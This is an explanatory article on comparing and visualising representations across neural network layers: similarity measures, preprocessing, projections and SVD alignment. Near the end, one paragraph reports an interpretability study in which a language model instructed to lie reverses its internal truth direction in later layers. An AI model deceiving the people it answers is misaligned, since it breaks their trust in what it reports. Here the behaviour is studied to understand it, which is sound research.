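# Matching Representations Across the Layers of a Neural Network

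## What it means to match two layers

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and computes a new one. The last list is the network's output, such as the probability of each digit that an image might show. The numbers along the way are called activations, and each position in a layer's list is a neuron. Matching representations across layers means finding what in one layer's list corresponds to what in another's. Researchers need these correspondences to follow information through a network and to draw pictures of successive layers that can be meaningfully compared.

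Matching two layers is difficult because each layer's activations are a list of numbers with no labels for what they represent. In most architectures, neuron 7 of layer 4 and neuron 7 of layer 5 have the same index but no other built-in correspondence.

### A layer as a matrix

The analyst first runs a fixed set of inputs through the network, records the activations at some layer, and stacks them into a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls this matrix the layer's representation. It captures the layer's behaviour only on the chosen inputs.

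Two layers give two matrices with the same number of rows, and often with little else in common. Here is an invented case with three inputs and two layers, P and Q:

| Input | Layer P | Layer Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (4, 0, 2) |
| B | (3, 2) | (4, 0, 6) |
| C | (1, 5) | (10, 0, 2) |

We can't subtract one of these matrices from the other because Q has more columns. Q's third neuron carries the same information as P's first, and Q's middle neuron carries none. Q's scale is also twice P's. Yet the three inputs have exactly the same arrangement in both matrices, up to a factor of two. A and B are 2 apart in P and 4 apart in Q, A and C are 3 and 6 apart, and B and C are about 3.6 and 7.2 apart.

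Whether P and Q "match" depends on what the analyst wants to match. The analyst can ask how an input's position relative to the other inputs changes between layers, which directions in the two layers correspond, which features correspond, or which whole layers correspond. Answering one of these questions rarely answers another.

### Points: the identity is known, the relations are not

The analyst fed input A to the network and knows which row belongs to it at every layer, so individual inputs don't need to be matched. The analyst still has to find how A's relations to B, C and the other inputs change between layers.

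One way to write those relations down is the Gram matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of inputs. Each entry is found by multiplying the two inputs' rows number by number and adding up the products. For A and B, the entry is 1×3 + 2×2 = 7 in layer P and 28 in layer Q. Every other entry is also four times larger in Q. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) explains that this table is useful because it keeps the distances and angles between inputs and drops the arbitrary coordinate frame. The table is also the same size for both layers, however wide they are.

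A nearest-neighbour graph keeps less information. For each input, the analyst finds the k closest other inputs at that layer and draws a link to each. With k = 1, A links to B, B links to A and C links to A in both P and Q. The graph ignores overall scale, which is often desirable, but it can also miss changes in relative distance. Moving C from (1, 5) to (1, 50) puts it sixteen times further from A without changing any links. Nonlinear embeddings such as t-SNE and UMAP start from neighbour relations of this kind, so this limitation matters later.

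### Directions and the residual stream

A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as two parts of neuron 1 to one part of neuron 2. If sentences about Paris differ from other sentences along some direction at layer 10, matching that direction to layer 20 means finding the direction along which they differ there.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have a structure that makes this question easier to pose. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, which the model keeps for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving out a normalisation step, as

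h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where the attention part mostly moves information between tokens, the MLP part transforms each token's vector separately, and h′(ℓ) is the stream after attention has made its addition. Unrolling the formula shows that the stream at any layer is the original token embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. The stream therefore has the same width throughout. The MLPs inside the layers do not: according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

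Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream's axes are arbitrary in theory. A rotation turns all the points about the origin without changing any distances or angles. If the stream and every matrix that interacts with it were rotated to match, the model would behave as before. In practice, the axes are less arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm that rescales each dimension separately.

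The engineer's rotation would have to be the same at every layer, since each layer adds to the output of the earlier ones. Two layers of one residual stream therefore share a set of axes, which two separately trained networks do not. The shared axes support a starting guess that a direction means the same thing at both layers, but its meaning can change a lot between them. The logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring matrix directly to an intermediate layer, relies on that guess and tends to produce gibberish at early layers. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a correction, the Jacobian lens. It inserts one matrix per layer, which estimates how a small change at that layer shifts the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts. If that matrix were the identity, the result would be the logit lens again.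 The Jacobian lens brings out meaningful words at earlier layers than the logit lens does, although its readings in roughly the first third of the model remain noisy.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a direction or learned unit that responds to some property of the input, such as whether the text is in French. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in the corresponding way. Many neurons respond to several unrelated properties, which makes matching features harder than it would be if each neuron stood for one feature.

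The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in small artificial networks. When a network had five features to represent in two dimensions, it represented only the two most important if the features were active all the time. If the features were mostly zero, it represented more of them, along overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, which means that reading off one feature also picks up a little of any overlapping feature that is active.

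Rarity helps even when two features share a single number, with one stored as positive values and the other as negative values. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, reads the positive feature correctly unless both features are active together, which almost never happens when features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ReLU's error approaches zero as the features become rarer, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

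Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and neurons that respond to several features do not prove it. Shi and colleagues note that a rotation can also produce such neurons. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't outnumber the neurons.

Researchers try to list a layer's features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that they train on the layer's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations c, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds x by adding up one direction f for each active feature, in proportion to its activation. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained,

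c = ReLU(Mx + b),  x̂ = Σ cᵢfᵢ,

and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁, the squared rebuilding error plus a penalty that pushes feature activations towards zero. Cunningham and colleagues used the same matrix M for both halves. Many later SAEs have two separate matrices, and *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) gives their roles: encoder directions detect a feature and decoder directions represent it. An analyst who compares features by direction therefore has to choose which of the two to compare. Recent SAEs are large. Those in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) have tens of thousands of features or more, of which hundreds are active at a time.

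An SAE's dictionary is an estimate of the model's features, and it can be wrong even when the SAE reconstructs activations well. Two SAE features can therefore match each other perfectly and both be artefacts. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close counterpart in the dictionary. SAEs may do better on real activations than on this test, which left out correlations between features.

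Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so feature numbers don't correspond across layers. A direction that persists in the residual stream may be feature 812 at one layer and feature 30,455 at the next. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) pairs features after training, treating the task as a problem of matching distributions. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) instead link features during training, by training those at each layer to predict those at the next.

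### Whole layers

The coarsest of the four questions is which layers resemble each other, within one network or between two. To answer it, the analyst computes a similarity score for every pair of representations. An earlier survey counted more than thirty such scores, and *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) sorts them into two broad camps. Some look for a mapping that aligns the neurons of the two layers. Others compare tables of the similarities between inputs, such as the Gram matrix, without aligning neurons. If a score of the second kind ignores overall scale, it would be perfect for P and Q, but it would not show that P's first neuron had become Q's third.

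### What should look different in a picture

People often judge correspondences by eye, from plots of one layer after another, so it matters what makes a plot change. Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, proposed that important changes in data should produce noticeable changes in the picture, and that noticeable changes in the picture should reflect important changes in data. They call a picture that hides an important change a jumbler, and one that exaggerates an unimportant change a misleader. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020), in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, applied this principle to neural networks and called it data-visual correspondence. In their version, the size of the visual change should also match the size of the change in data.

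Their example of a failure is a simple layer with two neurons that flips the sign of both activations, so that (1, 2) becomes (−1, −2). One way to animate the step from one layer to the next is to slide each point along a straight line from its old position to its new one. At time t, between 0 and 1, a point that started at x is at (1 − 2t)x. The point (1, 2) passes through (0.5, 1), reaches (0, 0) halfway through and continues to (−1, −2). Every other point reaches (0, 0) at the same moment, so the viewer sees the whole dataset collapse into a single dot and expand again.

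The collapse comes from reusing the first layer's axes for the second, which seemed natural only because both layers have two neurons. The network itself flipped both signs, which in two dimensions is a half-turn about the origin and leaves every distance between inputs unchanged. If the animation had rotated the points instead, (1, 2) would have been at (−2, 1) halfway through, still the same distance from the origin. Better still, the analyst could rotate the viewpoint along with the data, and the picture would not move.

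Singular value decomposition (SVD) extends this reasoning to any linear layer. It splits the layer's matrix into a rotation (possibly with a reflection), a separate stretch along each axis, and another rotation. For the sign-flipping layer, all the stretch factors equal 1, so removing the rotations leaves the activations unchanged. A layer that triples the first activation, sending (1, 2) to (3, 2), has stretch factors of 3 and 1, and rotating the view does not remove that stretch. Li and colleagues use SVD to align the pictures of successive layers.

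### Which differences count

Ignoring rotations is a choice, which Li and colleagues justify by claiming that rotations matter much less than stretches and nonlinear steps. The same small example shows the limits of that claim. If a ReLU follows the layer, (1, 2) passes through unchanged, but the sign-flipped version, (−1, −2), becomes (0, 0), so the rest of the network receives only zeros. A rotation leaves the network's behaviour unchanged only if the weights downstream compensate for it. The half-turn is therefore irrelevant to how inputs are arranged, but it may be all that matters for what the next layer does with them.

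Some axes also have fixed meanings. In the output layer of a digit classifier, one neuron stands for "3" and another for "8", and a comparison that ignores the order of neurons would treat a confident 3 and a confident 8 as the same answer, as Klabunde and colleagues observe. They list six families of change that a comparison may be designed to ignore:

| Change | Example: (1, 2) becomes | Distances between inputs | Angles between inputs |
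|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | (2, 1) | kept | kept |
| Rotation or reflection | (−1, −2) | kept | kept |
| Uniform scaling | (2, 4) | all multiplied by one factor | kept |
| Shift by a constant | (6, 2) | kept | generally lost |
| Any invertible linear map | (3, 2) | generally lost | generally lost |
| Invertible linear map plus shift | (8, 2) | generally lost | generally lost |

Researchers disagree about how far down this table to go. Raghu and colleagues argued for ignoring every invertible linear map, because the next linear layer could undo it without changing what the network computes. Kornblith and colleagues objected in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that training is sensitive to such maps. They also raised a practical problem: when layers have at least as many neurons as the analyst has inputs, nearly all of them count as identical under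 a score that ignores these maps. With three inputs and three neurons, for example, some linear map will carry almost any arrangement of the points onto almost any other. Convolutional image networks often have layers with more neurons than there are images in the training set.

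## Choosing inputs and preparing activations

Before matching two layers, an analyst has to decide which inputs to use, where in the network to record activations, how to turn each input's activations into one row, and whether to centre and rescale the values. Any of these decisions can change which inputs or layers appear similar.

### Selecting and recording inputs

The inputs can come from outside the network's training data. In *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, Li and Scheidegger (2021) probed the image classifier GoogLeNet with photographs from ImageNet, the dataset on which it is usually trained. They also ran experiments with a separate dataset of faces. Whatever their source, the inputs must vary in the respect the analyst cares about. For example, an analyst can't find where a language model separates English from French by using only English sentences.

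Too few inputs make unrelated layers look alike. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) filled 32 simulated layers with independent random numbers, using 10,000 inputs and 1,024 neurons per layer. Neighbouring layers still scored 0.09 on CKA, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. For random layers like these, CKA is roughly d/(n + d) with n inputs and d neurons, so 1,024 inputs would have given about 0.5. Fitted linear maps also overfit when there are too few inputs. For image collections the size of ImageNet, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that a diverse sample of 10,000 images was enough to estimate linear CKA accurately.

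When recording activations, the analyst must keep the rows in the same order at every layer. If row 7 holds the activations for one sentence at layer 4 and for a different sentence at layer 5, every method will still return a result, but it will be meaningless. The recording point also matters, because activations can differ greatly in scale before and after a normalisation step.

Activations can also overflow their number format. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that some activations in the language model Gemma-3 exceeded the largest value that the 16-bit format float16 can hold, roughly 65,500, and became infinite. A single infinite value makes its column's mean and every distance involving its row unusable. A format with a wider range avoids the problem.

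### One row per input

A language model produces a vector for every token, and a convolutional image network produces one for every position in the image. The analyst can treat each token as a separate input, keep the vector at one position per text (often the last), or average the vectors over all positions (mean pooling).

For images, the alternative to averaging is to concatenate the activations from every position, which often gives hundreds of thousands of columns. Li and Scheidegger averaged over neighbouring positions to reduce this to tens of thousands before applying UMAP. Averaging discards some information about where things are, so a dog on the left of a picture becomes harder to distinguish from a dog on the right.

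In language models, the first token complicates mean pooling. Many models start every text with a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. In the usual left-to-right models, each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the BOS vector at a given layer is the same for every text. The first token's vector can also have an unusually large norm (length). Gahtan and colleagues found that this norm peaked at about 310 times the usual size in Llama-3.1-8B, but at only 1.5 times in OLMo-2-7B.

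Averaging over tokens makes a constant of this size vary with the length of the text. Suppose the first token has an activation of 2,000 in some neuron and all other tokens are near zero there. The average is about 20 for a text of 100 tokens and about 10 for a text of 200 tokens. If other activations are around 1 or smaller, the two texts' averages will be far apart just because the texts differ in length.

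Gahtan and colleagues also tested how much pooling affects comparisons of layers. They ran 10,000 passages through sixteen language models, computed CKA between the layers of each model, and condensed the scores into an "effective depth", which is lower when the layers are more alike. They compared each model's effective depth with that of an idealised model whose layers all add equally large, unrelated updates. With ordinary mean pooling, fifteen models fell below this reference and Gemma-3-12B was 17% above it. Gemma-3-12B's high value came from a few very long vectors, and it fell to 34% below the reference, in line with the others, when they rescaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging.

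Keeping a single position instead can also affect the result. Using only the second token moved Qwen3.5-9B from 41% below the reference to 16% below. Reporting a result under at least two pooling choices is safer, as is recording whether the texts began with a BOS token. In Mistral-7B, *House of Cards* (2024) found extreme activations at the BOS token when there was one and at the first full stop otherwise.

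### Centring

Centring subtracts each column's average over the inputs from that column. Like any constant shift, it preserves the distances between activation vectors, but it can drastically change the angles between them and their Gram matrix.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, report an extreme case from XLNet, an older language model. In its final layer, one dimension averaged 180 while the others averaged about −0.08. Vectors that share such a large component point in nearly the same direction. One layer earlier, random pairs of tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means an identical direction), and a single dimension contributed more than 99% of it. An analyst who skipped centring could conclude that the layer hardly distinguishes between words.

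CKA includes centring in its formula, but orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation that brings one set of points closest to another, does not. Without centring, a large average activation in each layer can determine the rotation and leave the differences between inputs poorly aligned.

### Scaling a whole layer

The residual stream usually gets longer with depth because every layer adds to it. If each layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already there, the stream would have length 2 after 4 layers and length 8 after 64. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the stream grows faster when a layer's output partly aligns with it, and that it tends to grow unless the outputs systematically oppose it.

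Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, observed that the residual stream grew rapidly in Llama 3.1 70B. The layers' outputs grew more slowly, so most layers in the second half changed the stream proportionally less than those in the first half. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several designs that limit this growth by rescaling what enters or leaves the stream.

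If the analyst ignores this growth, inputs will seem to move apart from layer to layer even when their arrangement stays the same, as happened with layers P and Q. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) found that differences in scale between the layers of Gemma 2 also made matches between SAE features worse. They corrected for these differences by folding activation thresholds into the SAE weights.

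The simplest remedy is to divide each centred matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This gives all layers the same overall size and preserves relative distances within each layer. It also removes the growth from the data, so it would be wrong for a study of that growth.

A stronger remedy is to divide each row by its own length, which keeps only its direction. This resembles what most current language models do, since each layer normalises every token's vector before processing it. Discarding the lengths may also lose little information. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured seven models and found that vector lengths varied little within a layer. That can't be true of every token in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, where the first token's vector is far longer than the others.

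### When one column outweighs the rest

Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change the balance between its columns. In this invented layer of three neurons, inputs A and B are sentences about cats, C and D are sentences about cars, and the third neuron tracks something unrelated to the topic:

| Input | Raw activations | Nearest neighbour | Standardised | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cats) | (1, 5, 100) | C | (−1, 1, −1) | B |
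| B (cats) | (1, 5, 120) | D | (−1, 1, 1) | A |
| C (cars) | (3, 2, 100) | A | (1, −1, −1) | D |
| D (cars) | (3, 2, 120) | B | (1, −1, 1) | C |

In the raw data, A is 3.6 from C and 20 from B. Because of the third neuron, every cat sentence is closest to a car sentence. Centring doesn't help, because it doesn't change distances. Standardising subtracts each column's mean and then divides the column by its standard deviation. For the third neuron, the mean is 110 and the standard deviation is 10. After standardising, A is 2 from B and 2.8 from C, and every sentence's nearest neighbour is the other sentence on its topic.

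Standardising discards how much each neuron varied, which can do as much harm as the original problem. Suppose the layer had three more neurons, each with activation 0 for A and D and 0.01 for B and C. In the raw data these neurons make no practical difference. After standardising, each counts as much as any other neuron, and A's nearest neighbour becomes D, a sentence about cars. Standardising is also a poor fit for a comparison meant to ignore rotations, because rotating the data before standardising would give different distances.

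Real models have columns like the third neuron. Timkey and van Schijndel studied BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, and found that between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in the later layers. When they removed one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the remaining 767 explained less than 5% of the variance in the original cosine similarities. Standardising the activations made similarities between words agree better with human judgements. Other dimensions affected the models' predictions more when set to zero, which is a good reason not to let the rogue dimensions dominate the comparison.

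The effect of standardising depends partly on the text. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared similarity rankings before and after standardising. For LLaMA2, the rank correlation was 0.96 on one set of English sentences and only 0.65 on another.

### Massive activations

A massive activation is a single huge entry that occurs at very few tokens, whereas a rogue dimension is unusual across many tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) roughly defines a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. The largest in LLaMA2-7B was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. In that model, massive activations occurred in two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

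Standardising handles such entries badly. If one token out of 1,000 has the value 2,500 in a neuron's column and the rest lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the standard deviation is about 79. Dividing by it leaves the exceptional token almost 32 standard deviations from the mean and squeezes the other 999 into a range of about 0.01, making the differences between them negligible. Excluding the exceptional token before computing the mean and standard deviation works better.

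Leaving massive activations out of the analysis is different from removing them from the running model. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set just four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead did not change accuracy. The model depends on these values, but they act as constants and carry almost no information about the particular text.

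Massive activations can distort layer matching mainly because they start and stop abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B they appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found the same pattern in several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early steps add the huge values, the residual stream carries them forward, and a few late steps cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. If an analysis includes the affected tokens, a handful of entries can therefore make a long run of middle layers look nearly identical, with sharp breaks at both ends. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single channel in the input to one MLP controls whether a token develops massive activations.

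Some newer models have a different pattern. They use full attention in only a few layers and linear attention in the rest, which needs less computation because it compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public models of this general kind, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear. Massive activations peaked just before each full-attention layer. In the paper's smaller test models, they faded between the peaks when full attention was rare and persisted when it was common. Plotting the largest activation at every layer is an easy way to find out which pattern a model follows.

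### How the inputs shape the result

Ordinary inputs can dominate a comparison too. Large image classifiers often have long blocks of consecutive layers with nearly identical CKA scores. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) linked these blocks to one dominant principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. Removing that component nearly eliminated the blocks.

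Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced that component to a small group of images that produced very large activations. In one network these images had blue backgrounds, and in an otherwise identical network trained from a different random start they had white ones. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images removed the block in all three networks they tested this way, and in one of them 1% was enough. The block was not a measurement error, because these were real test images and the network did respond strongly to them. But the claim that those layers are nearly identical held for the full test set but not for the less dominant 90% of images.

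Li and Scheidegger computed CKA between GoogLeNet's layers using images from one ImageNet class at a time, and found that the scores also depend on the class. Their heat maps show the scores for four classes and how each class deviates from the average over all 1,000, but they don't summarise the size of the differences in a number. Small samples may account for some of the variation, since ImageNet's validation set, which they used for their main GoogLeNet analysis, has only 50 images per class. But some dependence is to be expected, because if a set contains only dogs, the score can reflect how the layers distinguish one dog picture from another, but not how they distinguish dogs from vehicles.

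The measured similarity between two networks also depends on the dataset. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets and found that similarity varied most across datasets for pairs with middling scores. The ranking of pairs by similarity was more consistent across datasets for self-supervised models, which learn without labels, than for models trained to classify images.

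Any correspondence between layers is therefore relative to the inputs used to find it. The claim that layer 12 resembles layer 15 is incomplete without those inputs, such as a specific set of 10,000 photographs, which another researcher would need in order to check it.

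## Viewing layers through linear projections

Once the activations are ready, the simplest way to draw a layer is to multiply its matrix X by a projection matrix P, which has one row per neuron and two columns:

Y = XP.

Each row of Y is one input's position on the screen. The columns of P normally have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the picture is a flat shadow of the data, without stretching. For a layer of three neurons, the P that keeps the first two and drops the third has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and an input with activations (2, 5, 7) lands at (2, 5).

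An input's position depends only on its own activations and on P. If its activations change by δ, its point moves by δP, regardless of its starting position or the other inputs. With the P above, raising neuron 1 by 3 moves any point 3 units to the right. The movement on screen is never longer than δ, so a large movement always reflects a large change in the activations. But a linear projection can hide a change, even a large and important one. Raising neuron 3 by 1,000, for example, doesn't move the point at all.

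The same goes for distances between inputs. Two groups that appear separate on the screen are separate in the layer, but groups may appear to overlap only because of the viewing angle.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses P from the data. It centres the inputs and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The first two directions become the columns of P. No other linear projection to two dimensions preserves more of the variance.

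The variance may have little to do with the analyst's question. In the earlier example of sentences about cats and cars, the neuron unrelated to the topic accounts for about 97% of the variance. The first principal component is that neuron alone, and it splits each topic in half. The topic appears only on the second component. If the layer had another unrelated neuron that varied as much, the topic would not appear in the two-dimensional projection.

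PCA also can't single out the best directions to plot when many components explain the same amount of variance. The last step of a classifier is usually a softmax, which turns the network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes and always gives one class a probability of nearly 1. Its outputs then lie near ten equally spaced points, and nine principal components each explain about 11% of the variance. In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger found a similar pattern in real softmax layers, where the first two components were not substantially better than the third.

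An analyst can also reuse one P as the data changes. Li and colleagues did this with the softmax outputs of a handwritten-digit classifier over 99 epochs (passes through the training data). The 1s moved to their own corner of the view at epoch 14 and the 7s at epoch 21. Because P was fixed, all of that movement came from changes in the network. Refitting PCA at every epoch would have added other movement. For instance, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the picture could flip between epochs even if the activations barely changed.

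### The Grand Tour and draggable axes

An analyst can animate many views instead of settling on one. The Grand Tour, which Daniel Asimov introduced in 1985, moves smoothly through a series of random projections. *Casting Multiple Shadows* (2020) writes it as Yₜ = XAₜ, where Aₜ is the projection matrix at time t. Li and colleagues describe it as rotating the data in its full space and then keeping two coordinates. Every frame is an ordinary linear projection, and in theory the tour eventually comes close to every possible view.

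Other tours are less random. A guided tour moves toward projections that score well on some measure, such as the distance between clusters, and a manual tour lets the user control the projection. *dtour* (2026) describes a browser-based tool that combines both with the random tour and runs smoothly with five million points.

The user steers the projection by changing the rows of P. Row i is the point where an input would land if neuron i had activation 1 and every other neuron had 0. The software draws a handle at that point, and dragging the handle changes the row. Suppose the user takes the projection at the start of this section and drags the third neuron's handle from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The columns of P become (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The first column is now too long, so the software rescales it to unit length, about (0.71, 0, 0.71). This moves both the first and third handles from (1,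 0) to (0.71, 0), so neurons 1 and 3 have equal weight in the horizontal coordinate. In general, the software also has to restore the right angle between the columns.

Manual control is also an easy way to test how sensitive a pattern is to particular parts of the projection, and *New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours* (2022) recommends it for this purpose. If two clusters merge as soon as the user shrinks one neuron's handle, the gap between them in that view depended on that neuron.

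### Two-way and three-way confusion

Handles are easiest to interpret at the softmax layer. Because the probabilities add up to 1, an input lands at the average of the ten handles, weighted by its probabilities. An input classified with complete confidence lands on the handle for its class, and one split evenly between two classes lands halfway between their handles.

Li and colleagues used this to study a classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of ten kinds of fashion item. They dragged the handles for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots into a triangle. Most of the points lay near its edges, so the network mostly confused two classes at a time, either sandals with sneakers or sneakers with ankle boots. Few points lay between sandals and ankle boots. When they did the same for pullovers, coats and shirts, points lay in the interior of the triangle as well as along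 its edges, which means the network gave substantial probability to all three classes for the interior images. A table of the classifier's mistakes would not show this difference, because it records only the top answer for each image.

Points in the middle of such a triangle can be ambiguous. If the three handles are evenly spread and as far out as the rules for P allow, the other seven handles all sit at the centre. A picture that the network confidently classifies as a bag then appears in the same place as one tied between pullover, coat and shirt. Colouring the points by class, or dragging the bag handle away, distinguishes the two cases.

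### Aligning layers through their weights

Li and colleagues started with a view chosen at the output and used the network's weights to derive the matching view one layer earlier. The output view alone doesn't determine the earlier one, because the neurons in the earlier layer have different meanings and there are often more of them.

Write an activation vector as a row x, and suppose that a linear layer turns it into xA. Its SVD is A = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are the two rotations and Σ holds the stretch factor σᵢ for each coordinate i, which is never negative. The layer's output is then

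xA = xUΣVᵀ.

Rotating the data and rotating the viewpoint produce the same pictures. Since UUᵀ is the identity,

xP = (xU)(UᵀP),

which means that x seen through P looks exactly like xU seen through UᵀP. A tour passes through both projections anyway, so the analyst can replace x with xU and still get every view. By the same argument, xUΣ can replace xUΣVᵀ. The analyst now picks a single projection, Q, and uses it for both layers while the data moves from xU to xUΣ. At time t, between 0 and 1, coordinate i is (1 − t + tσᵢ) times its starting value. The points stretch or shrink along fixed axes, and no coordinate changes sign on the way.

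Suppose a layer triples the first activation and then swaps the two neurons, so that (1, 2) becomes (2, 3). Moving the point straight from (1, 2) to (2, 3) would mix the tripling with the swap. In this layer's singular value decomposition, U is the identity, the stretch factors are 3 and 1, and Vᵀ is the swap. The aligned animation shows only the tripling, moving the point from (1, 2) to (3, 2).

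The two layers can have different widths. If 100 neurons feed into 10, at most 10 stretch factors are above zero, and at least 90 coordinates of xU, the directions the layer discards, shrink to zero during the animation. Unlike orthogonal Procrustes, which fits a rotation to the activations, the alignment uses only the weights, so changing the inputs can't alter it.

The analyst can't discard V, however, because if a ReLU comes next, it acts on the actual neurons and not on the rotated coordinates. Projecting xUΣ through Q gives the same view as projecting xA through VQ, so the software switches to VQ without a visible jump and holds that view while the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

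With the layers aligned in this way, Li and colleagues started from a view of the softmax layer that separated shoes from everything else and traced it back through the Fashion-MNIST network. Shoes were already separate at layer 5. A linear projection can't create a gap that isn't in the data, so the gap is real for the 500 or so images they plotted. An earlier layer might also separate shoes. Even if shoes overlap with other items in the matching view of layer 4, another view of that layer might separate them. Training a linear classifier on each layer and testing it on new images would be a better way to find the earliest layer that separates shoes, though it wouldn't show whether later layers use the separation.

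### When a rotation changes the computation

As the sign-flipping layer showed, a rotation that preserves the arrangement of the inputs can still change what a ReLU outputs, and a later rotation can't always undo that change. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the same point by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Both points have length √2 before the ReLU, but their outputs have lengths 1 and √2, so no rotation can make them match.

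In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which linear maps the rest of the network could undo. They asked when applying an invertible map M before the ReLU always has the same effect as applying some invertible map after it. This is possible only if M just reorders the neurons and multiplies each by a positive number. *Relative Representations* (2024) describes a similar restriction for GELU and sigmoid, two other common activation functions.

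Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on small image networks with about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. They applied a random map to one layer just before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. Accuracy fell considerably less when the map reordered and rescaled the neurons than when it rotated them, so retraining the later layers did not fully compensate for the rotation.

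Residual connections create a second problem, because they add a layer's output to its input. The sign-flipping layer from the first section sends (1, 2) to (−1, −2), and adding that to the input cancels it, giving (0, 0). With a layer that copies its input, the addition doubles the input to (2, 4). Both layers have stretch factors of 1, so SVD alignment shows them as identical despite these different results.

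In some cases the rotation is a computation the model performs. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as positions along one curve and the line width as positions along another. Certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that a count slightly below the line width aligns with that width, which indicates that the line is nearly full. An analyst who rotated each curve separately to make them match would hide this step.

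Changing the viewpoint can undo a rotation of all the data together, but not a rotation of one part relative to another. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report a relative rotation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They presented true and false statements under instructions either to be honest or to lie. For each instruction and layer, they computed the direction from the average false statement to the average true one. The honest and lying directions were roughly parallel at first, began to diverge around layer 9, and pointed almost opposite ways in the late layers. Yang and colleagues measured these angles in the full residual stream and used PCA only for display. Rotating all the activations together leaves the angles unchanged, so the choice of view cannot explain the result. The reversal may partly reflect the answer the model is about to give, which is the opposite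 one when it lies.

### Overlapping clusters, wide layers and branches

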